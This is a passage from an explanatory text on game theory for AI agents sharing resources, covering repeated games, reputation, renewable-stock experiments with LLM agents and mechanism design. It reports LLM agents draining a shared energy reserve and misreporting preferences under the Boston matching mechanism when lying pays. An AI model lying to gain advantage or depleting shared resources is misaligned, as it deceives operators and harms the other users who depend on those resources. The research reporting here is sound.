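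AI agents may play a round every minute, and companies value a payoff in the next minute almost as much as one in this minute. In practice, the discount factor δ is lower when an agent is likely to leave the cluster soon. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the others take k rounds to notice a defection, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 25/41, so agents with δ = 0.9 can sustain cooperation when detection takes four rounds but not when it takes five.

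All of this assumes that agents take later rounds into account. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares two kinds of agent. The first predicts the other players' next moves and picks the best reply for that round alone. The second infers their strategies and evaluates plans for the rest of the game. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, the first kind settles into an equilibrium of the single round and the second into an equilibrium of the repeated game. Simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B in five games were consistent with this. On the cluster, an agent of the first kind would respond to three cooperators with 31.25 units, however likely it was to meet them again.

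### The folk theorem

Grim trigger can support many arrangements besides an equal split. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than they would get in a Nash equilibrium of the single round. His equilibrium is *subgame perfect*, meaning that the strategies remain best responses after any history of play, so no player relies on a threat that it would not carry out. Grim trigger is subgame perfect on the cluster because using 20 units is the best response when the others use 20.

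Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. On the cluster, each agent's minimax payoff is zero, because the other three can fill the machine and leave it nothing to gain. Game theorists call such results folk theorems because the basic idea circulated before anyone published it.

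The stronger result needs a further condition when there are three or more players. Agents that fill the cluster to punish a defector earn nothing while they do so, so they need a reason to punish. In Fudenberg and Maskin's construction, punishers receive a slightly higher payoff afterwards if they carry out the punishment. This works only if one player can be rewarded without rewarding the others equally. Their counterexample is a game in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Two of them can hold the third to zero in a single round, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff below 1/4.

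The cluster meets this condition, so the theorem allows a very wide range of outcomes. One agent could earn 1,240 per round while the other three earn 420 each. With grim trigger, this split requires a discount factor of about 0.96, because an agent earning 420 would lose only 20 per round if punished. The agents could also do worse than in the one-round equilibrium, with each using 24 units and earning 96 because it expects punishment if it uses *less*.

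Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, concludes that almost any behaviour can arise in a perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game, so claiming that a particular behaviour does is meaningless. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove that repetition can sustain cooperation in the social dilemmas they study, but note that constant defection remains an equilibrium. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible on the cluster, but the agents still have to settle on it, for instance because an operator proposes 12.5 units each and every agent expects the others to comply.

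### Known end dates

Cooperation on the cluster is harder to justify if all the agents know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so all four agents use 20 units. They will do that whatever happens in the second-to-last round, so they gain nothing by holding back in that round. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

An uncertain end date doesn't always help sustain cooperation. Rasmusen distinguishes a game that will end at some unknown time before a fixed date from one that has the same chance of ending after every round. Cooperation still unravels in the first game, because the time remaining shrinks to nothing. In the second, the expected time remaining stays the same for as long as the game continues. Four companies whose contracts all expire by 31 December are in the first situation, even if any of them might leave sooner.

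The unravelling argument also depends on the single-round game having only one equilibrium. In a game like the shared cache, which has a good and a bad equilibrium, players can punish an earlier defection by playing the bad one at the end.

Language models rarely behave as the argument predicts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tracked play in games with a known length of ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and about 57 per cent of the time in the last. People in similar experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time at the end. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87 per cent, stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, and never cooperated in round ten.

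Gemini's pattern can be rational if some partners are not purely self-interested. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance of meeting a player committed to cooperating until someone defects is enough to sustain cooperation through most of a long game, because self-interested players then benefit from seeming committed too. With partners like Claude in the population, an agent has good reason not to defect until the last round.

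Even the experimenters may be unsure whether the agents know when a game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89 to 95 per cent through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma. This would have contradicted the theory if the models had known that round 15 was the last. An audit of the experiment found that nobody had told them, so their cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

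### Threats the group would rather drop

Grim trigger has another weakness. After one defection, it holds the four agents to 400 each forever, although all of them would gain by forgiving the defector and returning to 625. If they can talk, they will probably forgive it, and an agent that expects this won't be deterred by the threat. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out such threats, because it only checks whether a single agent would gain by abandoning the punishment alone, and here the agents would gain by abandoning it together.

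The group can avoid this problem with a punishment that benefits the punishers. Suppose a defector must use nothing in the next round while the other three use 20 units each, and then all four return to 12.5. The three earn 800 each in the punishment round, so they have no reason to cancel it. The defector loses 625, which outweighs its gain of 352 from defecting if the discount factor is above 0.56.

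The defector must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it refuses and uses 20 units, it earns 400 but must sit out the next round, where it loses 625. Accepting at once is better if δ is at least 0.64. Agents only slightly more patient than grim trigger requires can therefore use a one-round punishment that the group would not want to renegotiate. Unlike grim trigger, this punishment requires them to know which agent defected.

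### Imperfect detection

Agents on the cluster can notice a defection without any log. Each unit is worth 100 − X, where X is total use, so an agent can work out X from the speed of its own jobs. If the measurements are rough, agents will miss some defections.

Suppose the others detect a defection with probability p in each round, never make a false accusation, and respond with grim trigger. A defector still gains 352, but it now suffers the later losses only with probability p. Defecting once doesn't pay if

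352 ≤ p × 225δ/(1 − δ),

or p ≥ 1.5625(1 − δ)/δ. At a discount factor of 0.9, p must be at least about 0.17. If a single defection never pays, a series of them doesn't either, so the same condition covers an agent that plans to overuse until someone catches it.

Patient agents can therefore cooperate with much less monitoring. A detection rate of 1.6 per cent is enough at a discount factor of 0.99, but the agents have to catch every defection if the discount factor is 25/41.

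An agent can also defect by a smaller, harder-to-detect amount. If it uses d units more than 12.5, it gains d(37.5 − d). Five extra units raise total use by only 10 per cent but gain the agent 162.5, almost half of the largest possible gain. To deter this at a discount factor of 0.9, the others must detect it at least 8 per cent of the time, so an alarm that responds only to heavy overuse would not be enough.

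### False alarms and temporary punishment

A hardware fault or a burst of background work may also slow a cluster. Green and Porter (1984) studied the same problem among firms in a cartel in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals sell. A low price can mean that a rival sold too much, or only that demand was weak.

In their model, the firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a threshold. When the price falls below it, they return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so every price war follows a price drop that cheating didn't cause. The firms must still respond to these drops, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

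The same approach works on the cluster. Let p be the probability that an alarm goes off when one agent defects, and q the probability that it goes off when nobody does. After an alarm, all four agents use 20 units for T rounds and then return to 12.5. Let K = δ + δ² + … + δᵀ be the discounted length of the punishment. Defection doesn't pay if

K ≥ 1.5625/(p − 2.5625q).

The best punishment is the shortest one that still deters defection. With δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, K must be at least 4.2, which takes six rounds of punishment. Each agent then earns a discounted average of 586 per round. Permanent punishment would also deter defection, but the average would fall to 555 because a false alarm would eventually end cooperation for good.

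Without false alarms, patient agents could sustain cooperation at almost any detection rate. With false alarms, punishments of this kind work only if an alarm is at least 2.56 times as likely when an agent defects as when none does, however patient the agents are. An agreement on 15 units each lowers that ratio to 1.78 for the most profitable defection, but this defection is also smaller and harder to detect. An operator may therefore achieve more by reducing false alarms than by catching more defectors.

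### Reputation among changing partners

So far the same four agents have met in every round. If companies move their jobs between many clusters, a defector may never meet its victims again, and its next partners can respond only if they know what it did. Game theorists call cooperation based on such knowledge *indirect reciprocity*.

A reputation system needs a rule for judging behaviour. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) compares such rules using a simple game in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. The table shows the reputation that the first agent earns under four well-known rules.

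| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Image scoring uses *first-order* information, which covers only what an agent did, so an agent that refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation itself. Each agent would therefore rather leave punishment to others, and if they all do, defectors go unpunished. Cooperating without helping to punish defectors is called *second-order free-riding*.

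The other three rules use *higher-order* information because they also consider the recipient's reputation. Simple standing removes the penalty for refusing to help a defector. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to agents that help defectors. Under shunning, any agent that meets one with a bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whatever it does, so a single accident or mistaken judgment can cause bad reputations to spread through the population.

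Higher-order information has not helped language models so far. Tewolde and colleagues gave six models records of their partners' recent choices, either alone or with the records of those partners' earlier partners. The models cooperated slightly less with the longer records, and both versions of reputation worked less well than repeated play with the same partner. One possible reason is that judging a partner's partner takes several steps of reasoning, and the models had to invent the rule for doing so themselves.

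Punishment is also harder to target in a commons. An agent can refuse to help one bad partner, but if it retaliates by using more of a shared cluster, it harms everyone there. Reputation is easier to use when deciding whom to admit to a cluster or which cluster to join.

### An experiment with reputation and gossip

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let agents choose their partners. Twenty agents running on GPT-4o mini met in pairs. After each meeting, an agent wrote a short, scored assessment of its partner, updated its view of its own reputation, and decided whether to keep the partner as a contact. It could also gossip about the partner to another agent, which might then drop that partner too.

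The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and made investments in which one party could break an agreed split. The table shows how often they cooperated in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
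| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Most of the effect came from the agents' own assessments. Gossip added little, perhaps because about 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive. Praise helps agents find good partners but doesn't warn them about bad ones. Agents with high reputations formed tight clusters and cut off agents with low reputations.

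Several features of the experiment favoured cooperation. The prompts told agents to assess each other's trustworthiness and willingness to help, which may have encouraged them to cooperate. In the investment game, ten agents had altruistic personalities and ten had selfish ones, so the altruists could find each other. No agent could change its name, and none was instructed to cheat the system.

By contrast, Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points and assigned partners at random, which may explain why reputation helped less in their study. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether partner choice, personality or prompt wording caused the difference in results.

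### Whose reputation it is

An AI agent's reputation could attach to the running copy, the company that deployed it or the underlying model. If each copy has its own record, a company can escape a bad one by starting another copy. A record for the model is harder to escape, but every company that uses the model shares the damage when one of them defects, so no company bears the full consequences of its own defections. On the cluster, it is usually best to attach the record to the company, because the company gives the agent its instructions and receives the payoff.

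If providers rather than companies choose the strategy, they can discipline one another even without individual records. Shaki and colleagues model providers that see what happens in their clients' games but not which provider advised the other players. Their folk theorem shows that patient providers can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, with no provider able to gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. If a provider told its clients to defect, its rivals would see the overall proportions of moves change and could respond without identifying any individual defector.

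### Cheap new identities

A reputation deters defection only if its owner can't easily replace it. Suppose a company on the cluster can defect under one account and return in the next round under another. If the others trust newcomers immediately, the company gains 352 each time it defects and is never punished.

The others could make every newcomer sit out one round, as they would a defector. This removes the gain, but an honest newcomer loses 625. A refundable deposit is less wasteful. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain detection, a deposit of 391 that the company forfeits one round after defecting just cancels the gain. If detection is uncertain, the deposit must be larger. An operator that verifies which company owns each account can avoid both measures.

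Language models may be too generous to newcomers. In Tewolde and colleagues' reputation experiments, models cooperated more with partners that had no history than with partners that had cooperated in the previous round. Agents that respond this way give their partners an incentive to open a new account even when their record is good.

### Model updates

When a company switches its agent to a new model, the agent can behave very differently even though the company's name stays the same. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that cooperation rates fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, while they rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. After a change this large, even years of good conduct are a poor guide to what the agent will do next.

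Updates also weaken deterrence if the other agents respond by erasing the record. If such a reset occurs with probability u after each round, a punishment continues only when there is no reset, so δ(1 − u) replaces δ in the earlier conditions. With a discount factor of 0.9 and perfect detection, cooperation survives even if resets follow almost a third of rounds. If the others catch only 20 per cent of defections, resets can follow at most 1.5 per cent of rounds for cooperation to survive. Keeping the company's record across updates preserves the deterrent, although the others may still need to test how the new model behaves.

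### Complete logs

Software can record every request that every agent makes. A complete log makes detection nearly certain, shows who defected, and lets agents tell a hardware fault from overuse. In the theory above, this makes cooperation easier, but many language models cooperate less when they read more of the log.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The researchers instructed the models to aim for long-term rewards, told them that another round was very likely, and varied how many past rounds they could see, from none to 80. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as the visible history grew. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, but in only 21 per cent with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation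 stayed at 95 per cent or more.

The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an equally long one full of cooperation, the agents cooperated much more. An occasional defection leads to retaliation, and in a long history both stay visible for many rounds and discourage the agents from cooperating again. The result resembles grim trigger after a false alarm, although nobody told the agents to use that strategy.

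Models that kept cooperating wrote more about the future in their reasoning. To test whether such reasoning caused the cooperation, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games, including three that were not in the training data. But 98 per cent of the examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. All seven models were open models now well behind the best, and stronger models may handle long records better.

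An operator can keep the full log to identify defectors and show the agents only a short extract. Agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments usually cooperated most when they saw five rounds or fewer, and a short extract does not have to weaken deterrence. Even agents playing grim trigger need to see only the previous round, because once all four have switched to 20 units, each round contains the overuse that triggers the same response in the next.

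## Resources that regrow

If the four agents overuse the cluster today and cut back tomorrow, the cluster will run as fast tomorrow as if they had never overused it. With other resources, the effects of overuse last. Besides the pool of API credits, which refills once a day, Reid and colleagues mention a reservoir that energy-trading agents share. If the agents drain the reservoir, it stays low until enough water flows in.

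Game theorists call this kind of situation a *stochastic game*, even when nothing in it is random. The possible payoffs depend on a changing state, such as the water level, which past actions helped to determine. In a repeated game, the possible payoffs are the same every round, as Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) explain in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*.

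Damage to a shared resource can itself deter defection. In one simulation, a player who cooperated lost 1 and gave its partner a benefit of 1.8, but any defection reduced that benefit to 1.3 for the next round. Players that tended to copy successful strategies learned to cooperate if they could see the resource's current state, and mostly defected if they couldn't. In a variant where the benefit recovered only after someone cooperated, players mostly cooperated whether or not they could see the state, and cooperated more when they couldn't.

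### Growth and sustainable yield

The standard model of a renewable stock is *logistic growth*. If the environment can hold K units and the stock is S, the stock grows in one round by

rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the growth rate of a very small stock. A nearly empty stock grows slowly because there is little left to grow, and a nearly full one because there is little room. Growth peaks at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This peak is the *maximum sustainable yield*, the most that users can take every round without running the stock down.

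Suppose K is 60 and r is 0.611. Growth peaks at 9.17 units per round when the stock is 30, and it is 6.9 units when the stock is either 45 or 15. Users who take 6.9 units per round can therefore hold the stock steady at either level, but the lower one is unstable because if the stock slips below 15, it grows by less than they take and shrinks faster each round. Users who always take more than 9.17 units will eventually empty the stock from any starting level.

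### How much competing users leave

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) presents the best-known game of this type. Several users fish one stock, and whatever they leave, R, grows to R^α by the next round, where α is between 0 and 1. A user's payoff in each round is the logarithm of its catch, so each extra fish is worth less than the one before. As before, δ is the discount factor.

In equilibrium, each user catches a fixed share of the stock. If the stock is 1 per cent larger, a user's catch is about 1 per cent larger now, α per cent larger next round, α² per cent larger the round after, and so on. Adding up these discounted effects, a user that catches c maximises

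log c + [αδ/(1 − αδ)] log R.

The best choice is c = R(1 − αδ)/αδ. If αδ is 0.9, each user catches one ninth as much as the group leaves behind. A planner who controls the whole catch makes this trade-off once, so the total catch is R/9 and 90 per cent of the stock remains. Four competing users each catch R/9, so only 9/13 of the stock remains, or about 69 per cent. In general, a planner leaves a share αδ, and n competing users leave

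αδ/(n − (n − 1)αδ),

which follows from the solution for any number of users in *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018).

Overfishing never wipes out the stock in this model, because a tiny stock grows extremely fast. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) also considers a stock that grows by a constant factor. Suppose the stock left after fishing grows by 25 per cent each round, and δ is 0.9. Under a planner, the stock increases by 12.5 per cent per round, because 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. With four competing users, it shrinks by about 13 per cent per round and eventually disappears.

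Competing users leave too few fish because the others catch a share of the stock, including part of whatever one user spares. Amir and Nannerup show that this accounts for the entire loss in the Levhari–Mirman model. If all users must commit at the start to a catch for every future round, nobody can respond to a larger stock by catching more, and selfish users choose the same total catch as the planner. Amir and Nannerup therefore suggest that regulators could require binding plans if the stock's growth is predictable.

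Users who remember past catches can also do better by threatening to return to competitive fishing if anyone cheats. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) gives conditions under which such threats can support an efficient outcome.

A resource game may also have several equilibria. Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, studies a more general model in which users respond only to the current stock. If the resource is productive enough, there are infinitely many equilibria, and some keep the stock close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. Depletion doesn't prove that users are impatient, because the same users with the same discount rate can also have an equilibrium in which they all drain the resource as fast as possible. Saving is pointless for each user if everyone else is draining it.

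### The energy reserve experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether LLM agents would preserve a stock of this kind. Four copies of one model played households that produce some of their own electricity. Each day, a household had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which it could store in its own battery or add to a shared reserve. Each night it needed 10 kWh, but it could switch off up to 3 kWh of that use. If they switched nothing off, the households were short by 2.75 kWh each, or 11 kWh in total, which they could draw from the reserve. If the reserve ran out, they had to buy expensive power from the grid.

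The reserve held up to 60 kWh, grew logistically and started half full, the level at which it renewed fastest. Heavy use gradually reduced its capacity. The researchers varied the growth rate so that the group's shortage was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak renewal. Another condition combined faster renewal with a larger shortage, again 1.2 times peak renewal.

Each agent's goal, set in the prompt, was to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that draining the reserve would reduce its capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve it. The agents could not communicate or see one another's actions, and they did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds. Each model played ten runs per condition.

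The table shows the *reserve gap*, which is how far, on average, the reserve was below its most productive level, as a share of that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below that level, and a gap of 1 means it was always empty.

| Shortage relative to peak renewal | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, faster renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
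| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |

The reserve held up when demand stayed at or below peak renewal. When demand was 1.2 times peak renewal, the agents almost emptied the slower reserve in 29 of 30 runs. This happened on average in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT. The agents that drained the reserve also paid for the grid power, and they bought more than 93 per cent of it in the second half of the run.

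The group could have prevented this by using about 1.83 kWh less per round, since peak renewal in that condition was 9.17 kWh. Each agent would have had to switch off only 0.46 of its 3 flexible kWh. An empty reserve does not renew, so after it ran out each agent was short by the full 2.75 kWh.

### Two benchmarks and the case for impatience

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the agents with two computed benchmarks, in which buying a unit from the grid costs twice as much as switching one off. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to maximise their total payoff, and in the second, each household maximises only its own. With a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks keep the reserve at or above its most productive level in every condition, so neither scarcity nor selfishness alone made depletion inevitable.

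A rough calculation shows why patient, selfish users would preserve the reserve without the threat of punishment. Suppose three agents each give up 0.46 kWh per round and the fourth gives up nothing. If the reserve starts half full, it runs out after about 21 rounds, and the fourth agent must then give up 2.75 kWh per round. Ignoring wear on the reserve, giving up nothing at first benefits the fourth agent only if its discount factor is below about 0.92.

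When the researchers lowered the selfish benchmark's discount factor to 0.90, it also drained the slower reserve under scarcity. GPT's reserve gaps fell between the benchmark's gaps at 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's fell between those at 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's were close to those at 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behaved like impatient optimisers. They do not claim to have measured an internal discount factor, and they accept that poor planning, a partial understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could also explain the results.

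### Other explanations for the depletion

Grok's results also fit a much simpler rule, in which agents always store their surplus and meet all their demand, drawing any shortfall from the reserve until it runs out. The middle row shows the gaps that the study's equations give for this rule.

| Shortage relative to peak renewal | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2, faster renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
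| Agents that never hold back | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Selfish benchmark, discount factor 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |

The simple rule matches Grok in all three conditions, while the benchmark at 0.90 is far off when renewal is faster. The rule produces no gap when demand is at or below peak renewal, so the models' success there is not evidence of restraint. GPT and Gemini showed some restraint under scarcity, but not enough.

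These figures don't rule out impatience, because an extremely impatient agent would also never hold back. More direct tests give little evidence of it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that small Qwen models discounted later rewards three to eight times less steeply than people did. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the models in the energy experiment, was among those that nearly always avoided investments that would pay out too late to meet a deadline. That shows it can reason about time, but doesn't show that it is patient. A single discount factor may also not describe LLMs well. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones did not fit normal discounting.

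The agents were not told when the run would end, so an agent might also have cared about the future but expected the run to end soon. A discount factor of 0.90 is equivalent to expecting nine more rounds on average, and a factor of 0.95 is equivalent to expecting 19. The experiment cannot distinguish this expectation from impatience.

#### Expectations about the other agents

Patient agents may have drained the reserve because they expected the others to. If the other three give up nothing, an agent can save the reserve only by giving up the whole 1.83 kWh per round itself. Otherwise, it can draw freely for about nine rounds before the reserve runs out. By the same rough calculation, saving the reserve alone is worthwhile only if the agent's discount factor is above about 0.96. At 0.95, therefore, an agent does better to conserve if the others conserve and to drain if they drain. The situation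 resembles a stag hunt, and agents that could not talk had no way to reassure one another.

Each agent's prompt also gave the current state of the reserve but not its earlier levels, so the agent could not tell whether the reserve was falling. By assuming that the other three households had the same shortage as its own, it could have calculated that the four together would need 11 kWh, more than the inflow of 9.17 kWh. It had no record of past withdrawals, so it could not use threats of the kind Cave describes. The selfish benchmark does not use such threats either, so their absence alone cannot explain why the agents did worse than the benchmark.

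#### Acting on delayed effects

Each agent might have drained the reserve even if it had been the only user. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* reports an experiment in which 83 people, most of them from Norway's fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone. They built 60 per cent too much fishing capacity on average and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its optimal level. Groups of people also struggled in *Behavioral patterns behind the demise of the commons*, where only 2 of 31 settled at the maximum sustainable yield of the virtual forest they were harvesting.

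AI agents that work alone can also neglect delayed effects. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 frontier models buy stock for a simulated food wholesaler over 90 days. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule. In some runs, customers who received too little cut their later orders. Across 323 such runs by nine of the models, the models wrote down the link between short supply and smaller orders in 21 per cent of runs. They also protected all customers within three days in only 4 per cent of the 323.

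Agents can deplete a resource even when they know how much they can sustainably take. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), GPT-4o mini answered every question about sustainable harvests correctly, but its group exhausted the shared pool within two rounds when one agent had more power than the rest. Among agents with equal power, models that did better on these questions tended to preserve the pool for longer. Repeating the energy experiment with one agent controlling the whole reserve would show how much of the depletion comes from sharing it.

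#### Model size and reasoning effort

GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are small models, and the main runs used low reasoning effort. Larger models might do better, but Bansal and colleagues found that even frontier models often failed to act on delayed effects.

The researchers repeated the condition that combined the slower reserve with demand at 1.2 times peak renewal, but at high reasoning effort. Gemini's average gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. On average, all three models still let the reserve fall below its most productive level.

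Low effort therefore explains much of why Gemini depleted the resource, but not why the other two models did. Gemini's improvement suggests that its problem was poor planning more than a fixed lack of concern for the future. However, reasoning may also change how patient a model is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that one small Qwen model became less patient when it wrote out its reasoning, while a larger one became more patient.

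#### What the benchmark leaves out

The selfish benchmark also makes each user choose fixed fractions for how much to contribute, switch off and request, which it can't change later. A user that switches off no demand while the reserve is full therefore can't start doing so when the reserve runs out, and must buy its entire shortage from the grid at twice the cost. The LLM agents had no such restriction. Grok's agents bought only about 28 kWh from the grid in a typical run, so they must have covered most of their shortage after the reserve ran out by switching off demand. Draining the reserve was therefore less costly for the LLM agents than for the benchmark's users.

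Fixed fractions also prevent users from responding when others save. In the Levhari–Mirman model, that response makes competing users take too much, although the energy reserve differs from that model in other ways. The computer search finds only approximate equilibria and doesn't rule out a second equilibrium in which patient users drain the reserve. If the benchmark's users could adjust to the reserve's level each round, as the LLM agents could, even those with a discount factor of 0.95 might deplete it.

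## Prices, quotas and allocation rules

An operator that controls a shared resource can change the game agents play by charging for use, capping it or auctioning access, so it does not have to rely on their restraint. *Mechanism design* is the branch of game theory that studies how to choose such rules. The designer starts with a desired result and looks for a *mechanism* that leads self-interested agents to produce it. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what agents do or report into allocations, payments or penalties.

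### A fee equal to the harm

On the cluster, each extra unit that one agent uses lowers the value of every other unit in use by 1. At the social optimum, the other three agents use 37.5 units between them, so an extra unit reduces the value they get by 37.5. The agent that uses it ignores this loss unless the operator charges a fee of 37.5 per unit. Economists call such a charge a *Pigouvian tax*, after Arthur Pigou.

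With the fee, agent i's payoff is x_i(62.5 − X), and in equilibrium each agent uses 12.5 units. If one agent uses d more units, it loses d², whereas without the fee it would gain d(37.5 − d).

Each agent earns 625 from computing and pays about 469 in fees, which leaves about 156. Each earned 400 with no rules, so all four would oppose the fee if the operator kept the money.

The operator can return the money, as long as no agent's refund depends on its own use. If it split the revenue of 1,875 equally, each agent would get back a quarter of its own fees, so the fee would in effect be about 28 and each agent would use 14.4 units. The operator can instead pay each agent the average of what the other three paid. An agent then can't raise its refund by using more, so all four still choose 12.5 units. The refunds add up to what the operator collected, and each agent ends up with 625.

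*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses similar charges for the AI industry, including taxes on data-centre electricity, carbon emissions and the number of calculations a company runs. It also cites Korinek and Lockwood's proposal for a "token tax" on the AI output that companies sell.

### Fees compared with quotas

A quota of 12.5 units per agent gives the same result on the cluster without payments. It also works on agents that don't respond to incentives. In the collective-risk game described earlier, some models contributed almost the same amount whether the risk was 10 or 90 per cent, and a fee might not affect such agents much either.

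A fee works better when the operator doesn't know how much the agents need. Suppose a unit is worth 140 − X on busy days and 60 − X on quiet days, and half of all days are busy. The agents know whether a day is busy or quiet, but the operator has to set one rule for both kinds of day. The table shows the total payoff, including any fees.

| | Busy day | Quiet day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3,136 | 576 | 1,856 |
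| Quota of 12.5 units each | 4,500 | 576 | 2,538 |
| Fee of 37.5 per unit | 4,756 | 756 | 2,756 |
| Best possible | 4,900 | 900 | 2,900 |

With the fee, the agents use 82 units on busy days and 18 on quiet ones. The quota limits them to 50 on busy days, when more would be better, and has no effect on quiet days, when they would use only 48 anyway.

The quota is better if heavy use is disastrous. If the cluster crashed whenever total use passed 70 units, the agents would crash it every busy day under the fee and never under the quota. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that quotas tend to do better than prices when the harm from extra use rises steeply, and worse when it rises slowly.

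An operator can also issue permits for 50 units and let the agents trade them, as in cap-and-trade schemes for pollution. The total then stays fixed, but agents with urgent jobs can buy permits from the others.

### Honest reports

An operator has to know how much each agent values computing to choose a good fee or quota, but an agent may gain by exaggerating that value. A mechanism is *incentive-compatible* if honest reporting is an equilibrium. It is *strategy-proof* if honesty is each agent's best choice whatever the others report, so no agent has to predict the others' reports.

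The *revelation principle* makes the designer's search much easier. If any mechanism produces a certain result in equilibrium, so can an incentive-compatible one that only asks agents for their private information. Suppose two agents bid for a slot, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. If each agent's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each bids half its value in equilibrium. The operator could instead ask for their values and enter half of each as a bid on the agent's behalf. An agent gains nothing by lying to this operator, because lying has the same effect as bidding something other than half its value in the original auction.

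The revelation principle implies that if no mechanism with honest reporting as an equilibrium can produce a result, no mechanism can. The principle doesn't guarantee that honesty is the only equilibrium or that the reports are short enough to be practical.

LLM agents seem to respond strongly to whether lying benefits them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules for assigning people to places such as jobs. Under random serial dictatorship, in which participants take turns in random order and each receives its favourite remaining option, the agents were almost always honest. Strategy-proof rules, under which no participant can gain by lying, worked better with the agents than with people. But the agents misreported extensively under the Boston mechanism, which fills as many first choices as it can before it considers second choices. A participant that honestly lists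 a popular option first can lose its second choice as a result. An operator should not count on LLM agents to be honest when they can gain by lying, even if people often are.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction

The best-known strategy-proof auction is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) auction. Agents report what each possible outcome is worth to them, and the operator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each agent then pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the others.

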